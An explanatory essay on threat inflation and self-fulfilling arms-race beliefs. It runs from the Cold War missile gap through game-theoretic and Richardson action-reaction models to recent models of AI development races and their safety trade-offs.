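# Threat inflation and self-fulfilling arms-race beliefs, from the missile gap to AI

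## What makes an arms-race belief self-fulfilling

In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was about to take a long lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), land-based missiles that can carry a nuclear warhead between continents. Soviet engineers had tested one in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass production. In February 1960, US intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode, give the true figure as four. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* quotes the former nuclear adviser Daniel Ellsberg, who put the American force at about forty. The "missile gap"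 of American politics was therefore in America's favour.

Both countries then built ICBMs in large numbers, and by October 1972 American intelligence counted more than 1,500 Soviet launchers. The forecast of 1960 and the arsenal of 1972 alone fit two explanations. The Americans may have foreseen the build-up but got the date wrong, or they may have armed against missiles that did not exist, and the Soviet Union armed in reply. In the second case, the missile gap was a self-fulfilling arms-race belief, a false or premature belief about a rival's build-up that leads to that build-up. RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023) lists an "artificial intelligence gap" with China among current American fears of falling behind.

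### Error, caution and exaggeration

Thrall and Cramer, who edited a volume of essays on the subject, define threat inflation as an effort by elites to create concern about a threat beyond what "disinterested analysis would justify". This definition fits the Bush administration's argument for invading Iraq in 2003, the case behind much of this literature. It fits arms races less well, because a government can come to overestimate a threat without anyone trying to exaggerate it. For arms races, it is more useful to define threat inflation as presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports, or believing it to be.

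The word "available" matters because analysts can read their evidence fairly and still be badly wrong. In June 1961, they could not confirm any ICBM launch sites outside the Soviet test range. Yet they thought the evidence good enough to support at least two to four operational site complexes, according to an estimate the CIA (1961) has since released. Bird and Bird call the missile-gap estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". The analysts' strongest evidence was the continued flight-testing of the first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, from which they inferred that the Soviets would deploy it in large numbers. They did not know that Soviet leaders had decided to deploy very few.

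Other overestimates come from planning for the worst, which can be rational. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011), the sociologist Michael Biggs explains the logic with a bank run. A depositor who hears a rumour loses little by withdrawing money from a sound bank but loses everything by leaving it in a failing one, so it can make sense to withdraw even when the rumour is probably false. Similarly, a defence planner who buys too many missiles wastes money, but one who buys too few might lose a war, so planners can prepare for the worst case without believing it. The problem arises when people describe the worst case without saying how likely it is. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* compares this to warning a skier on a beginners' slope in New Hampshire about avalanches with stories of helicopter skiers buried in the Rockies, which are true but leave the skier misinformed.

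Then there is deliberate exaggeration. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, offers four signs that separate threat inflation from ordinary conservatism, any one of which is enough:

1. claims beyond the range that disinterested experts would find plausible;
2. a run of worst-case claims on factual questions that have little to do with one another;
3. a lower standard of proof for alarming intelligence than for reassuring intelligence;
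4. circular argument, as when officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence of his weapons and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

Kaufmann finds all four in the case for the Iraq war. The run of worst-case claims seems the most useful test for a historian, since people who are merely ignorant should sometimes guess low, but the missile gap shows the test's limits. Bird and Bird note that the highest figures came from the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet force. But the Army and Navy, whose estimates were very conservative, also guessed too high. Analysts who share a mistaken assumption will all err in the same direction, even when they act in good faith.

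Scholars disagree about whether threat inflation usually comes from sincere error or deliberate deception. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper objects that definitions of the term often fail to distinguish misperception, spontaneous public fear and calculated persuasion. *Alarums and Excursions* treats leaders' deliberate deception of the public as the main cause. It suggests that academics prefer to diagnose misperception partly because this flatters them by casting them as the people who can correct leaders' mistakes. Survey experiments in *The Damocles Delusion* point towards sincere error. Feeling powerful led participants to think intuitively, which made threats seem larger. The distinction hardly matters to a rival, which faces the same missiles either way, but it matters greatly for the remedy, because better satellites can correct an honest mistake but may do nothing about exaggeration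 motivated by budgets.

### What the estimates measured

The missile-gap figures came from National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the joint written judgements of the US intelligence agencies, in which an agency may record a dissent. By September 1961 satellite photographs had persuaded most of the agencies that the Soviet missile force was tiny. In that month's NIE, reproduced in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), the Air Force's intelligence chief still held that the Soviets had about 50 operational launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963. So there is often no single answer to what the United States believed.

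Agencies also produced two kinds of estimate. A capability estimate is how many missiles a rival could build at full effort, and an intention estimate is how many it is likely to build. The two can differ by hundreds of missiles and both be right. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told a congressional committee that there was no missile gap, because the agencies now looked at what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. Senators were suspicious of the change, and a week later the CIA director, Allen Dulles, assured them that it did not rest only on a "new yardstick", since fresh evidence had also given his analysts a better understanding of Soviet decisions. The difference matters when scoring old forecasts, because a capability estimate may have been accurate even if the rival never came close to it. A politician who quotes such an estimate as a prediction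 inflates the threat.

The number of Soviet missiles mattered because a large enough force would make a first strike possible. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them, and a second strike is the retaliation a country can still deliver afterwards. A small missile force can devastate cities, but a first strike needs a much larger one. An earlier State Department *National Intelligence Estimate* outlined three possible Soviet programmes and judged that either of the two larger ones would threaten the American bomber force's air bases from the beginning of 1961. Range also mattered, because the medium-range missiles that Soviet engineers had mastered first flew about 700 to 1,000 nautical miles, far enough to hit Western Europe from Soviet soil but not the United States. A Soviet Union with many of these missiles and four ICBMs was dangerous,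 but its force was very different from the one forecast.

### The four links

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a sound bank that collapses in 1932 because its depositors believe a rumour of its collapse. It also describes two nations that believe war is inevitable. Each responds to the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" moves of its own, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps cause it.

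Biggs reduces the idea to three steps. X believes that Y is p; X therefore does b; because of b, Y becomes p. Most of the difficulty is in the last step. Y must really change, and must change because of what X did. If X only comes to see confirmation everywhere, that is ordinary bias. In an arms race it helps to divide that step in two, since the rival is a government with choices of its own and may react in ways that nobody forecast. That gives four links:

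1. **Overestimate.** A state believes that a rival's programme is larger or faster than it is.
2. **Response at home.** Because of that belief, the state arms more than it otherwise would.
3. **Counter-response.** Because of that arming, the rival arms more than it otherwise would.
4. **Resemblance.** The rival's resulting force looks like the one in the original estimate.

An arms-race belief fulfills itself only if a state overestimates its rival, acts on the overestimate, and provokes a counter-response that makes the belief true. If the original estimate was accurate, it was just a good forecast, and if the state never acts on its mistake, the rival has nothing to respond to. The atomic bomb shows what happens when the counter-response is missing. Scientists in the United States urged their government to build one because they feared a German bomb, but Hitler decided against an all-out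 effort in June 1942, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and Germany never built the weapon. The Soviet Union, which stole American secrets, got its own bomb sooner than it otherwise could have. That was a momentous result of a false belief, but it did not make the belief about Germany true. Similarly, the United States invaded Iraq, and the feared arsenal did not appear. The political scientist Charles Glaser uses the term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up poorly matched to a state's security environment. Such arming can be costly and dangerous even if it does not make the original fear come true.

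A rival can also react in a way that doesn't fulfill the forecast. If it responds to missiles by building submarines, it has joined an arms race without confirming a forecast that it would build missiles. If it gives up, the forecast has defeated itself, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy". Houghton discusses both self-fulfilling and self-defeating prophecies in *The Role of Self-Fulfilling and Self-Negating Prophecies in International Relations*. Self-defeating prophecies make forecasts harder to score, because a warning may not come true if people act on it.

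Judging whether a forecast fulfilled itself means deciding how closely the outcome must resemble it, and how soon. The agencies' February 1960 estimate projected 250 to 350 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1962. A later NIE in the State Department collection gave the same range for mid-1965, so the number arrived three years late, and it consisted almost entirely of a newer generation of missile. The timing has to count for something, even if some would call this a fulfilled prophecy, because a forecast with no deadline comes true for any rival that eventually arms.

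### Other explanations of the same facts

A false alarm can be followed by a build-up at home and then one abroad without having caused either. The simplest alternative is that the forecasters mistook the missile and the year but correctly judged the Soviet ambition, which was what mattered. The Soviet missile programme began soon after the Second World War, when Soviet engineers started working with captured German equipment and specialists. While American analysts were searching for the SS-6, two successors were already in development. Merton rightly warns that the prophet "will cite the actual course of events as proof", but sometimes those events do show that the prophet was right.

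Both sides may instead have been responding to the same change in technology. Soviet theorists thought nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and guidance systems together amounted to a revolution in warfare, and the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* links Khrushchev's restructuring of the armed forces, which began in 1956, to that view. If two governments each conclude that missiles are the future, they will build them at about the same time, whatever they think of each other.

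Domestic interests can also explain an arms buildup. *Alarums and Excursions* argues that estimates of danger serve policies somebody already wanted, rather than prompting them. A few services and organisations benefit from a weapons programme and have every reason to lobby for it, while the costs are spread so thinly over taxpayers that few object. If the Air Force would have got its missiles anyway, an accurate estimate would have changed the speeches but not the number of missiles ordered. The same could be true of the rival's armed forces, in which case their buildup would not be a response to the first one.

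Finally, the rival may have bluffed. From January 1957 Soviet statements made the ICBM programme sound far more advanced than it was, and in February 1959 Khrushchev announced that mass production was under way. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported in 1961 that the boasts were empty. Unlike the other explanations, a bluff is compatible with all four links. But Soviet claims fed American fear and contributed to the overestimate, so an account that begins with that fear is incomplete.

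The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, calls the idea of a US-led cycle of action and reaction "generally bogus" and denies that it ever had an empirical basis. NIPP (2021) is especially scornful of accounts that cast Soviet leaders as victims reacting to American hubris. Swaine (2022), in *Threat Inflation and the Chinese Military*, calls the possibility of a "vicious cycle" between inflated American fears and Chinese reactions obvious. These positions are less opposed than they sound, because such a cycle could occur in a particular case even if it is not the general pattern.

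### The race that nobody saw

To choose between these explanations, we would need to know what race would have followed a correct estimate. Suppose everyone in Washington had known in 1958 that the Soviet Union would have four ICBM launchers in mid-1961. We would need to know how many missiles the United States would have ordered to judge whether the false estimate caused the American buildup. To judge whether it also caused the Soviet response, we would need to know how many missiles Khrushchev and his successors would have built when facing that smaller American force. We can't observe either number. A correct estimate might also have only delayed the race or stopped it at a lower level, rather than preventing it.

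Merton invented his bank, so he could stipulate that it would have survived without the rumour. Biggs reviews statistical work on American bank failures in the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932, in which Merton set his parable. The banks that failed already differed in basic ways from those that survived, and there is little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. Runs could do damage, and in the panic of 1893 they seem to have forced sound banks to suspend withdrawals. But in the textbook example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, the frightened depositors were mostly right about which banks were weak. That is a reason for caution about the arms-race version, even if it seems intuitively obvious.

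The participants also cannot settle whether their belief helped cause the arms race or only predicted it. By Biggs's definition, the people involved in a self-fulfilling prophecy think their belief merely reflected reality, when it helped to create it. To them, it feels the same as a correct forecast. An official's claim that events proved the alarm right is therefore weak evidence about what caused the race, and so is an official's later regret at having joined it.

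What researchers can do is test the links separately.

| Kind of evidence | Links it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal models | Whether a response and counter-response could follow from a false belief | Whether any real government behaved that way |
| Statistical tests | Response and counter-response, on average over many years or countries | What leaders believed, and whether a common cause moved both sides |
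| Declassified estimates beside later counts | Overestimate and resemblance | Why either side built anything |
| Decision records | Response at home; counter-response, if the rival's archives are open | Reasons that officials kept off paper, or wrote down for show |
| Scored forecasts | Overestimate, across many cases | Whether the forecast altered the outcome |
| Programme histories | Counter-response and resemblance, through dates and designs | How large the programme would have grown undisturbed |
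| Experiments | Response and counter-response, with beliefs that the researcher controls | Whether governments act like the people in the experiment |

Experiments come closest to supplying the missing comparison, because a researcher can give one group a false belief but not another and observe what each does. Dates are cruder evidence but hard to dispute. If a rival began a programme before the build-up that supposedly provoked it, the build-up did not start the programme, though it may have enlarged it.

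The surviving records also cover the American side better than the Soviet side. The CIA has released some 200 documents on the missile gap alone, so the American overestimate is easy to establish and the American response can at least be traced. But those American estimates can show only what Washington thought Moscow was doing, not how the Soviets actually responded.

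## Game theory of mutual fear and false information

Whether a false forecast can start an arms race depends on what two governments would do if they believed it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, is one way to work that out. Its models are simple, and most of their results follow from a few assumptions about what each side wants and knows.

### The security dilemma

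In 1950 the political scientist John Herz used the term "security dilemma" for situations in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another state less safe. No higher authority protects states from one another, so they arm, and their neighbours can't be sure that the arms are only for protection. The historian Herbert Butterfield described the same predicament in 1951. He stressed that people who know their own intentions are peaceful struggle to see why anyone would fear them.

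*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) quotes Secretary of State Dean Acheson telling a Senate committee in 1949 that any nation which took the NATO treaty as a threat should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." On this reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence of Soviet guilt.

Jervis's 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, contrasts two models of rivalry between states. In the spiral model, arming provokes a fearful rival, so restraint can calm the competition. Restraint can make things worse in the deterrence model, where the rival is ambitious and weakness tempts it.

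Robert Jervis's 1978 article "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" explains why the dilemma is worse at some times than others. One variable is whether attacking is easier than defending. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of offence, a state can answer its rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival's next reply is smaller still, and the race ends. If offence has the advantage, states must react quickly and strongly. The other variable is whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid Germany's coast and seize its colonies.

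| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | Most dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | A dilemma remains, but both sides may find enough security |
| **They look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states get some warning | Safest: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons |

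Leaders' beliefs about these variables can matter more than the truth. Before 1914 European governments thought offence had a big advantage, so Jervis is not surprised that Lewis Richardson's equations of mutual arming fit those years well. Trenches and machine guns then proved the governments wrong. An arms race can therefore also result from a mistake about technology, even if each side counts the other's weapons correctly.

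ICBMs suited both a first strike and a second strike, so a country could infer little about its rival's intentions from a growing ICBM force. But submarine-launched missiles were of little use against other submarines. If both sides relied on these missiles, Jervis argues, each could build as many as it liked and the other would have no military need to respond. An overestimate of hundreds of missiles would then be harmless, unless leaders thought that falling behind made them look weak.

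### A forecast in a two-player game

Suppose two states choose at the same time whether to arm. Each values mutual restraint at 4, arming alone at 3, an arms race at 2, and restraint against an armed rival at 0. Theorists call this ordering a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit.

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. The average payoff is 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from arming. Restraint is therefore better only if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* > 2/3.

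If each state puts the probability *p* that the other will hold back at 0.8, restraint is worth 3.2 and arming 2.8, so both hold back. If an alarming forecast then lowers *p* to 0.6 on both sides, restraint is worth 2.4 and arming 2.6, so both arm, and each ends up with 2 instead of 4. Each sees the other arming, which seems to confirm the forecast, and anyone who had argued for 0.8 looks naive, even though neither state would have armed without the forecast.

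If the states choose simultaneously, both have to become more afraid for an arms race to start, but if they choose in turn, one frightened state is enough. It arms, and the other sees the weapons and must choose between payoffs of 0 and 2. The sequential version is closer to the missile gap, in which the initial mistake was American.

A large exaggeration may also have less effect than a small one. A forecast that cut *p* from 0.95 to 0.70 would change nothing, because 0.70 is still above the threshold.

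Exaggerating the consequences of falling behind can have the same effect as exaggerating the chance that the rival will arm. If restraint against an armed rival is worth −10 instead of 0, a state will hold back only if *p* is above 12/13, or about 92 per cent, so states that put *p* at 0.8 will arm without any new forecast. If such restraint is worth 1, the threshold drops to 1/2 and the forecast has no effect. Jervis thinks this fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma more than anything else. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country would be safe even if the Soviets took the lead, while its advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain".

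If the value of arming alone rises from 3 to 5, each state would rather get ahead than settle for mutual restraint. Arming is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint at every probability. The game is now a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both states arm whether the forecast is 0.8 or 0.6, and even if each is certain that the other will hold back. An observer would still see an alarm followed by two build-ups, as in the Stag Hunt.

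In a third game, Chicken, an arms race is the worst outcome for both states. A state that expects its rival to arm therefore does better by not arming, so the forecast discourages arming instead of encouraging it.

| Game | Both hold back | Arm alone | Both arm | Hold back alone | Effect of lowering *p* from 0.8 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | The state switches to arming |
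| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | None: it arms anyway |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 | The state switches to restraint |

These results assume that each side chooses only once. Jervis notes that if a Prisoner's Dilemma repeats indefinitely, arming is no longer the only rational response, and expectations matter again.

### What a build-up reveals

In the worked game, the probability *p* was given. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd 1997) models how states might revise such a belief when they watch each other arm. Some states in the model are greedy and others want only security. No state knows which kind it faces or how much the other side fears it, though each has imperfect intelligence. The states choose whether to build weapons, observe each other's choice, and may go to war.

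An arms build-up is ambiguous because frightened states build as well as greedy ones. Suppose a rival has a 20 per cent chance of being greedy, greedy states always build, and half of the states that only want security build out of fear. A state that sees its rival build should then raise the probability that the rival is greedy to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one in three. If the rival doesn't build, the probability falls to zero.

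Kydd finds that such suspicion would grow even between perfectly rational states, though earlier writers often blamed it on psychological bias. A state that arms because of a false alarm looks greedier than it is to a rival that sees the new missiles but not the mistaken estimate behind them. A rival that knew about the alarm could draw a milder conclusion, so the model has to include each side's beliefs about the other's fear. By this logic, Khrushchev had some reason to see American missiles as a sign of fright rather than aggression, because his own boasts had fed American fears.

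Kydd finds that states can also signal good intentions by holding back, and that weak states, and states for which racing and war would be very costly, are especially likely to do so. The gesture has to carry some risk, because an aggressor can easily copy a concession with no military value, but a peaceful state won't dare to make one that leaves it defenceless. Kydd also assumes that striking first brings an advantage, because otherwise two security-seeking states would have no reason to fight.

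### How a small chance of hostility spreads

If greedy states are rare enough in Kydd's model, security-seekers have no reason to arm. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) reach a more pessimistic result in *Arms Races and Negotiations* by letting governments differ by degrees.

In their game, building weapons has a cost *c*, which is different for each government and which only that government knows. A government that doesn't build while its rival does suffers a loss *d*, which is larger than any possible *c*. A government that builds alone makes a small gain *μ*. If it thinks that its rival will build with probability *q*, it builds when

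*c* ≤ (1 − *q*)*μ* + *qd*.

The right-hand side is the expected benefit of building, which combines the gain if the rival holds back with the loss avoided if the rival builds. Governments with a cost below *μ*, the hostile types, build regardless of what the rival does. There may be very few of them.

Suppose *d* is 10, *μ* is 0.1, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. Only 1.25 per cent of governments are hostile, but fear of them leads any government with a cost below about 0.22 to build, which raises the share of builders to 2.8 per cent. That larger share frightens governments with slightly higher costs into building, and the share rises to 4.7 per cent. It reaches 10 per cent at the fifth step and 39 per cent at the tenth, and by the fifteenth every government builds. These are steps in reasoning, not in time, so rational governments would build immediately.

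The result depends on an assumption that Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. If *F*(*c*) is the share of governments with a cost of *c* or less, then *F*(*c*)*d* must be at least *c* at every level of cost. This means there must always be enough slightly less reluctant governments to frighten the next group into arming. An even spread of costs meets the condition, but it fails if nearly all governments find arming very unattractive. If only 10 per cent of governments in the example had costs below 6, a government with a cost of 6 would expect a benefit of only about 1.1 from building, so it would not build and the fear would spread no further.

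In this game, an arms race happens even though no player believes anything false and everyone knows that a hostile rival is very unlikely. The game is therefore a poor model of the missile gap, which rested on a false belief, but it is a good reason to doubt that accurate missile counts would always prevent a race. Knowing the rival's motives would help more, since Baliga and Sjöström show that fear cannot spread in this way if even one side's type is public knowledge.

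Talking can also help, even though every government wants its rival to disarm and so has a reason to pose as peaceful. In the equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström construct, the most peaceful and the most hostile governments both send friendly messages. Governments in between send hostile ones, because they most want to know what the other side will do. Two friendly messages therefore rule out the middle group on both sides, which breaks the chain of fear. If the most hostile governments are rare enough, the probability of an arms race falls from one to nearly zero. Experimenters have since tested a version of the game on people.

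Friendly messages are still risky, however. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one, with no intention of keeping to the limit.

### When restraint invites attack

Baliga and Sjöström admit that their paper cannot settle the argument between the spiral and deterrence models, because they assume that mutual distrust causes the trouble. Supporters of deterrence reject that assumption. They think some states want to expand and will do so when they can, so a rival's restraint gives those states an opportunity instead of reassuring them.

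States can err by taking the security dilemma too seriously. Many people in Britain believed that needless hostility had caused the First World War, and Jervis argues that this disposed them to treat Hitler as a leader with limited grievances. Their policy would have suited an insecure Germany, but it "helped destroy Europe". Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, adds that Stalin approved the North Korean invasion of 1950 only because he was convinced that the United States would not resist. A more threatening American posture might have prevented that war. In 1946 the Soviet diplomat Maxim Litvinov privately told an American journalist that the Soviet Union would answer Western concessions with further demands.

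The deterrence model can apply even if the rival is mostly afraid. Some governments feel secure only when their neighbours are weak, and Jervis concedes that conciliating such a government would be as dangerous as appeasing an aggressor. A state that overestimates such a rival's missiles and arms in response may still have chosen the right policy. If the rival then does nothing, critics will say the threat was imaginary, even though the weapons may have kept the peace.

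That argument is hard to refute, but peace after a build-up doesn't confirm it, because the rival may never have planned to attack. Deterrence also works only if the rival believes it will be safe if it doesn't attack, which Acheson took for granted. When striking first gives an advantage, a state that arms to deter its rival can make that rival more likely to attack out of fear.

### Racing to build a dangerous technology

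In models of AI races, the winner's own technology may harm everyone, a danger that missile models usually leave out. The best-known such model is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each team has a level of capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The less safe the winner is, the greater the chance of disaster.

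Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman compared races in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. When teams are strongly hostile, the race can be more dangerous if they know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager explain why in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023). When two teams know the gap in capability between them, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by their enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much a team minds losing to its rival. If enmity is 0.9, a leader with a gap of 0.45 chooses a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50 per cent chance of disaster. With a gap of 0.09, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent.

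The formula suggests how an "AI gap" could do harm even without provoking the rival. A leader who mistook a lead of 0.45 for one of 0.09 would raise the risk of disaster from 50 to 90 per cent. This example goes beyond the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which teams may not know a rival's capability but always know the correct odds.

They also assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager allow for luck, which matters less as a parameter they call decisiveness rises. When decisiveness is high, a small lead almost guarantees victory. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to pay off. Teams that learn they are far apart from their rivals can take fewer risks, while teams that learn they are close take more. In the main simulation, public information was safer than secrecy until decisiveness reached about 6,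 a level at which a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time, and secrecy was safer above that.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap to illustrate the dangers of private information. The United States rushed because it thought it was far behind, and they suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing its true strength. This is plausible, but the case fits their model badly. States in the model know their own capability and have an accurate idea of what rivals are likely to have, whereas American analysts were wrong about the Soviet Union. Emery-Xu and colleagues also write that Soviet leaders knew they were ahead, although the paper's own figures for 1961 put the United States far ahead. The case comes from a table with one historical example in each of its four cells, and four chosen examples can't test a theory.

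Secrecy looks more harmful when rivals can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that share a risk of disaster and can agree to slow down, but see each other's internal progress only after a delay. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a company can build before its rival reacts, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams choose only once, so they can't use what they learn to punish a cheat. This difference largely explains why information about rivals can be dangerous in their model but helpful in the 2026 one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing is likely to encourage secrecy.

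### Does self-interest favour racing to superintelligence?

Opponents of a pause on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work, often assume a Prisoner's Dilemma. They argue that the United States is better off racing whatever China does, and vice versa. If they are right, forecasts about the other side cannot change either side's decision.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the AI race is instead a trust dilemma, also called a Stag Hunt, because racing is so dangerous to the racers themselves that each would prefer mutual restraint. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the first country to build artificial general intelligence would gain a decisive advantage, partly because rivals could steal the model or threaten to attack. If a state gains no more by racing against a rival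 that holds back than by holding back too, it has no reason to race against that rival, though it may still race against one that doesn't hold back.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model the disagreement numerically. Two states each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the AI, which does harm *C* to both states. The 15 per cent is an assumption, loosely based on surveys of AI researchers.

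For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with luck playing only a small part, their formulas give these results:

- if *C* is below about 1.6, both race whatever they expect of the other;
- if *C* is above about 8.9, both pause whatever they expect;
- in between, each prefers to do whatever the other does.

A forecast about the rival can fulfil itself only in the middle range. If *C* is 2, a state pauses only if it thinks the other is more than about 79 per cent likely to pause. If *C* is 4, about 31 per cent is enough. Fear of AI therefore encourages a state to pause, while fear of the rival encourages it to race, and people can inflate either fear. When luck matters more, the middle range shifts down to between about 0.8 and 2.2, because speed is less likely to decide the winner. When the states are unequal, the leader may pause while the laggard gambles on catching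 up.

The most doubtful part of the model is its treatment of a pause. The formulas assume that if both states pause, one still wins the contest, but with no risk of disaster. A real moratorium might leave both without superintelligence for many years, and the model has no payoff for that outcome. It also treats *C* as an objective fact, the same for both states, although Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that governments act on perceptions. They argue that the perceived cost has been rising since 2023, citing open letters, polls and safety summits. This is better evidence about researchers and the public than about the leaders who would make the decision. Two of the seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

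### Finding the payoffs in real cases

None of these models can identify which game two real governments were playing, because governments in a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma can build the same weapons in the same order, and either greed or fear can motivate a hostile act. Jervis concludes that historians have to consult the archives, where the records of a government caught in a security dilemma should show that it was frightened, regretted the conflict and was interested in ways to stabilise it. He expects disagreement even then, since historians still argue about whether the First World War fits this description.

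The models also treat each state as one person with one set of beliefs, but the American government was divided during the missile gap. A preference for an arms race can seem irrational for a country but make sense for its leaders, since a president facing an election may prefer a race to looking weak.

Occasionally an official did write the payoffs down. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to extend a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build. It compared the results if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did, and it recommended building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

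## Action-reaction equations and statistical tests of them

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist known for his work on weather, modelled arms races without payoffs. He started during the First World War, while serving with the Friends Ambulance Unit, and wrote that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The equations became the standard form of the action-reaction model, in which each side's weapons programme is mainly a response to the other's actual or expected programme. Researchers have tested them far more often than game theory because they can use military budgets to estimate the terms.

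### Richardson's two equations

Let *x* and *y* be the levels of arms of two countries, A and B. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, writes the equations as

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left-hand side is the rate at which a country adds arms. The first term on the right is its response to the rival's arms. The second, which Richardson called "fatigue", is the restraint from the cost of the country's own arms, and it grows as the country adds more. The last is grievance, a constant pressure to arm regardless of how many arms the rival has.

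Arms stop changing when both speeds are zero, at *x* = (*ky* + *g*)/*a* and *y* = (*lx* + *h*)/*b*. Suppose A then adds one extra unit. B wants *l*/*b* more units in reply, and A wants *kl*/*ab* more in reply to that. If this fraction is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the race dies away. If it is above 1, each round is bigger and the race never ends. The balance is therefore stable only if

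*ab* > *kl*,

which means that restraint must outweigh response. Calculus gives the same answer. Small departures from the balance change as e^(*λt*), where (*λ* + *a*)(*λ* + *b*) = *kl*, and both solutions for *λ* are negative exactly when *ab* > *kl*.

If each of two countries has a response of 0.5, a restraint of 1 and a grievance of 10, both settle at 20, because 0.5 × 20 + 10 = 20. This balance is stable because the product of their restraints (1) is greater than the product of their responses (0.25). Smith notes that three countries can be unstable even if every pair of them is stable, as happens when a third country with the same values is added. Each country then has two rivals, so its total response is 1, which equals its restraint, and the grievance term makes all three countries' levels rise without limit.

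### Adding an overestimate

In Richardson's model, each country sees the other's arms correctly. If A instead sees B's arms as *m* times their true level, A's response is *kmy*. When *m* is 1.5, A sees B's 20 units as 30 and builds more, and B responds by building more too. They settle where *x* = 0.75*y* + 10 and *y* = 0.5*x* + 10, which gives 28 for A and 24 for B. B has now built 4 of the 10 extra units that A imagined. A sees B's 24 units as 36 and may conclude that its first estimate was too low.

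| A's overestimate (*m*) | A's first estimate of B | A settles at | B settles at | Share of imagined units that become real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (1) | 20 | 20 | 20 | – |
| 1.5 | 30 | 28 | 24 | 40% |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 50% |
| 3 | 60 | 100 | 60 | 100% |
| 4 | 80 | No stable level | No stable level | – |

The share in the last column is 1/(4 − *m*), so the bigger the exaggeration, the more fully it comes true. At *m* = 3 the original estimate comes exactly true. Every exaggeration has some effect here, unlike in the Stag Hunt, where an exaggeration mattered only if it pushed a state across a threshold.

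Errors on both sides compound. If each country sees the other as 50 per cent larger than it is, both settle at 40, more than the 30 that each first feared. The stability condition becomes *ab* > *m*₁*m*₂*kl*, where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the factors by which the two sides overestimate each other, so in this example their product must be below 4. If both sides overestimate by a factor of two or more, there is no stable level.

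The kind of error also matters. If A always overestimates B's arms by 10 units, the effect is the same as if A had a larger grievance. A settles at about 26.7 units and B at about 23.3, and no fixed error can make the race unstable.

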